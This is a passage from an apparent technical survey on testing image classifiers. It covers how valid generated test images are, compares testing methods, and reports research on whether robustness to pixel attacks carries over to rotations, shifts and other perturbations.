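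An image that people read as both a 4 and a 9 has no single correct label, so a tester can't mark the classifier's answer wrong. Such images can still show which classes a classifier confuses. When researchers mixed up some training labels, searching for such images revealed the problem sooner than the standard test set did.

A tester can make generated images more typical by moving each list *w* towards the average list w̄:

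w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0.6 the list moves 40% of the way to the average. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) combined this with a search for images that change a classifier's answer. For handwritten digits, people accepted 44% of the images at ψ = 1 and 80% at ψ = 0.6, but a measure of variety fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Each percentage comes from only 25 images, so 0.6 may not be the best setting. Images closer to the average can still be expected to be easier to recognise but to include fewer of the unusual inputs that a tester wants.

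### How many generated images are valid

Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five image generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They collected images that changed a classifier's answer and asked 220 people what each image showed. An image was valid if people could recognise it as a member of any class, such as a digit. It kept its label if they saw the same class as in the seed.

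The table gives the share of images that met both conditions, calculated from the published results. Two people judged each image, and the figures leave out images on which they disagreed.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 99% | 48% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, with patches or changes of light | 74% | 60% |
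| DeepJanus | The outline of a vector drawing | 93% | 5% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside an image generator | 53% | 37% |
| SINVAD | The list of numbers behind an image | 58% | 8% |

SINVAD's images of house numbers were usually recognisable, and people judged 90% of them valid. But only 9% of the valid images still showed the original digit. Most of the apparent failures could therefore have been correct classifications of a different digit.

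Each kind of generator failed for a different reason. DeepXplore did not limit the total change to an image and turned some images almost completely white. SINVAD let its lists of numbers go outside the range that occurred in the autoencoder's training. DeepJanus converts a digit to a vector drawing, which suits white strokes on a black background but not photographs of house numbers.

The low scores for house numbers may be partly due to the seeds. These photographs are small and blurry, and people might have misread some of them even without changes. This could help explain why DLFuzz's faint noise appeared to change the label of half its valid images.

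Automatic checks were only partly useful. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs that reject images unlike the classifier's training data, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time on average. One program rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted, probably because those digits have faint noise in the background, which is plain black in the training images. On photographs of everyday objects, both programs accepted every image, including some that people found meaningless. Neither program checks whether the image still belongs to the seed's class.

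Better image generators help with some kinds of image. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of study with 364 people and added a *diffusion model*, which creates images by gradually removing noise. With the larger of two search steps, 86% of the diffusion model's answer-changing images of pizza were valid and kept their label, compared with 44% for a generative adversarial network. On handwritten digits, the figures were 14% for the diffusion model and 44% for the adversarial network. The diffusion model was adapted from an early version of Stable Diffusion trained on colour pictures, which may explain its lower figure on digits. Current generators would probably do better.

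### The methods compared

The table summarises the main methods. "Answers" means that the tester only needs to run the model and read its output, although some searches also use the model's probabilities.

| Method | Access to the model | Size of change | Source of the label | Typical invalid input | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from facts | Answers | Any | Rules and seed facts | A true statement labelled false because a database is incomplete | Missing knowledge, failed inferences |
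| Edited logic problem | Answers | A few statements | Solver | English that does not match the formula | Overlooked edits, remembered answers |
| Rewritten program | Answers | Any | Seed, or running the program | A rewrite that changes behaviour | Reliance on names and layout |
| Edited scene | Answers | One object, or the whole image if repainted | Rule written by the tester | An object in the wrong place | Ignored objects, wrong reactions |
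| Solved pattern of units | Internal values | Small | Copied from seed | A digit that people now read differently | Errors in rarely used parts of a network |
| Gradient-based attack | Gradients | Tiny for each pixel | Copied from seed | A changed digit, if the limit is too high | Sensitivity to fine patterns |
| Noise, blur or fog | Answers | Slight to severe | Copied from seed | An image too damaged to recognise | Lower accuracy in poor conditions |
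| Learned model of the data | Usually answers | Any | Requested class or human judgement | A realistic image of another class | Errors on unusual but realistic inputs |

### Whether robustness carries over

Experiments on images suggest that testers can't count on a model that withstands one method to withstand the others, so they can't simply use whichever method needs the fewest resources.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted it as correct only if the classifier was right every time. These are the results for small colour photographs of animals and vehicles:

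| How the network was trained | Unchanged images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| On gradient-based pixel attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| On random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| On the worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

Training on pixel attacks barely helped with rotations and shifts, and on handwritten digits it lowered the worst-case score from 26.0% to 1.2%. All these networks are now old, but the result shows that resistance to tiny pixel changes does not guarantee resistance to other changes that people hardly notice.

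Gradients were also a poor way to find rotations and shifts that the network gets wrong. After 200 gradient steps, the ordinary network still got 62.7% of the photographs right, slightly more than after a single random rotation and shift. Taking the worst of ten random tries lowered its accuracy to 20.1%. As an image turns, the network's error rises and falls many times, so a gradient search gets stuck on a small peak. Because a rotation and shift involve only three numbers (one angle and two distances), a tester can try many combinations, which would be impossible with thousands of independent pixels.

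Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the two kinds of robustness must conflict in a simple artificial task. The label is +1 or −1, and each input contains one strong clue and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak clues and one choice of the task's settings, the numbers for the label +1 are:

- The strong clue averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
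- Each weak clue averages only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.
- The weak clues together add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100.

For the label −1, the averages are negative. A model can use either the strong clue or the sum of the weak ones and be right 97.7% of the time.

Now suppose an attack lowers every clue by 0.04. The strong clue hardly changes, but the sum falls by 400, from about 200 to about −200. A shift has the opposite effect. It moves the strong clue to a different position, where a model that expects it in its usual place won't find it, but it barely affects the sum. Each model therefore resists one attack and fails under the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that if a shift can move the strong clue to any of *N* positions, every model's average error over the two attacks is at least

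1/2 − O(1/√N),

which is close to guessing when *N* is large.

The conflict between resisting pixel attacks and resisting rotations and shifts is less extreme on real images. On the same set of photographs that Engstrom and colleagues used, a network trained on both kinds of attack kept 65.7% accuracy when each image received whichever attack was worse for it. A network trained only on pixel attacks kept 8.7%, and one trained only on rotations and shifts kept none. Without any conflict, 71.0% would have been possible, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

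Recent work by Xie and colleagues finds a larger conflict between resisting pixel attacks and resisting colour changes. They tested existing training methods on photographs from 100 classes. One method had 25.5% accuracy under pixel attacks but only 2.9% under colour changes, while another had 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which sends different kinds of attack through different parts of the network, had 13.6% and 37.4%. This is a better balance, but its accuracy under pixel attacks is still little more than half of the best score.

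Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to others. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a network that already resisted pixel attacks and trained it further on one kind of change at a time, from a set of 21 that included fog, blur and swirling distortions. More training on pixel attacks helped with most of the other changes, but training on most of the others weakened resistance to pixel attacks. This imbalance is partly due to the starting point, since the network had more resistance to pixel attacks to lose. Network design also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained many networks on pixel attacks alone and found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, generally coped better with other changes than attention-based ones.

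Different tests can also miss different failures in the same model. *DecisionRobust* (2026) applied several common kinds of image damage to five models. Combining them exposed more failures in every model than any one kind did, even after checks removed images whose labels might no longer be correct. Lowering the resolution looked like the second most harmful kind for every model before these checks, but it fell behind random noise for two of them afterward.

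Applying two methods to the same image produces inputs that neither produces alone. Tramèr and Boneh rotated and shifted images by part of the permitted amount and used the rest for a pixel attack. The accuracy of the network trained on both attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on photographs, and that of a similar network fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits.
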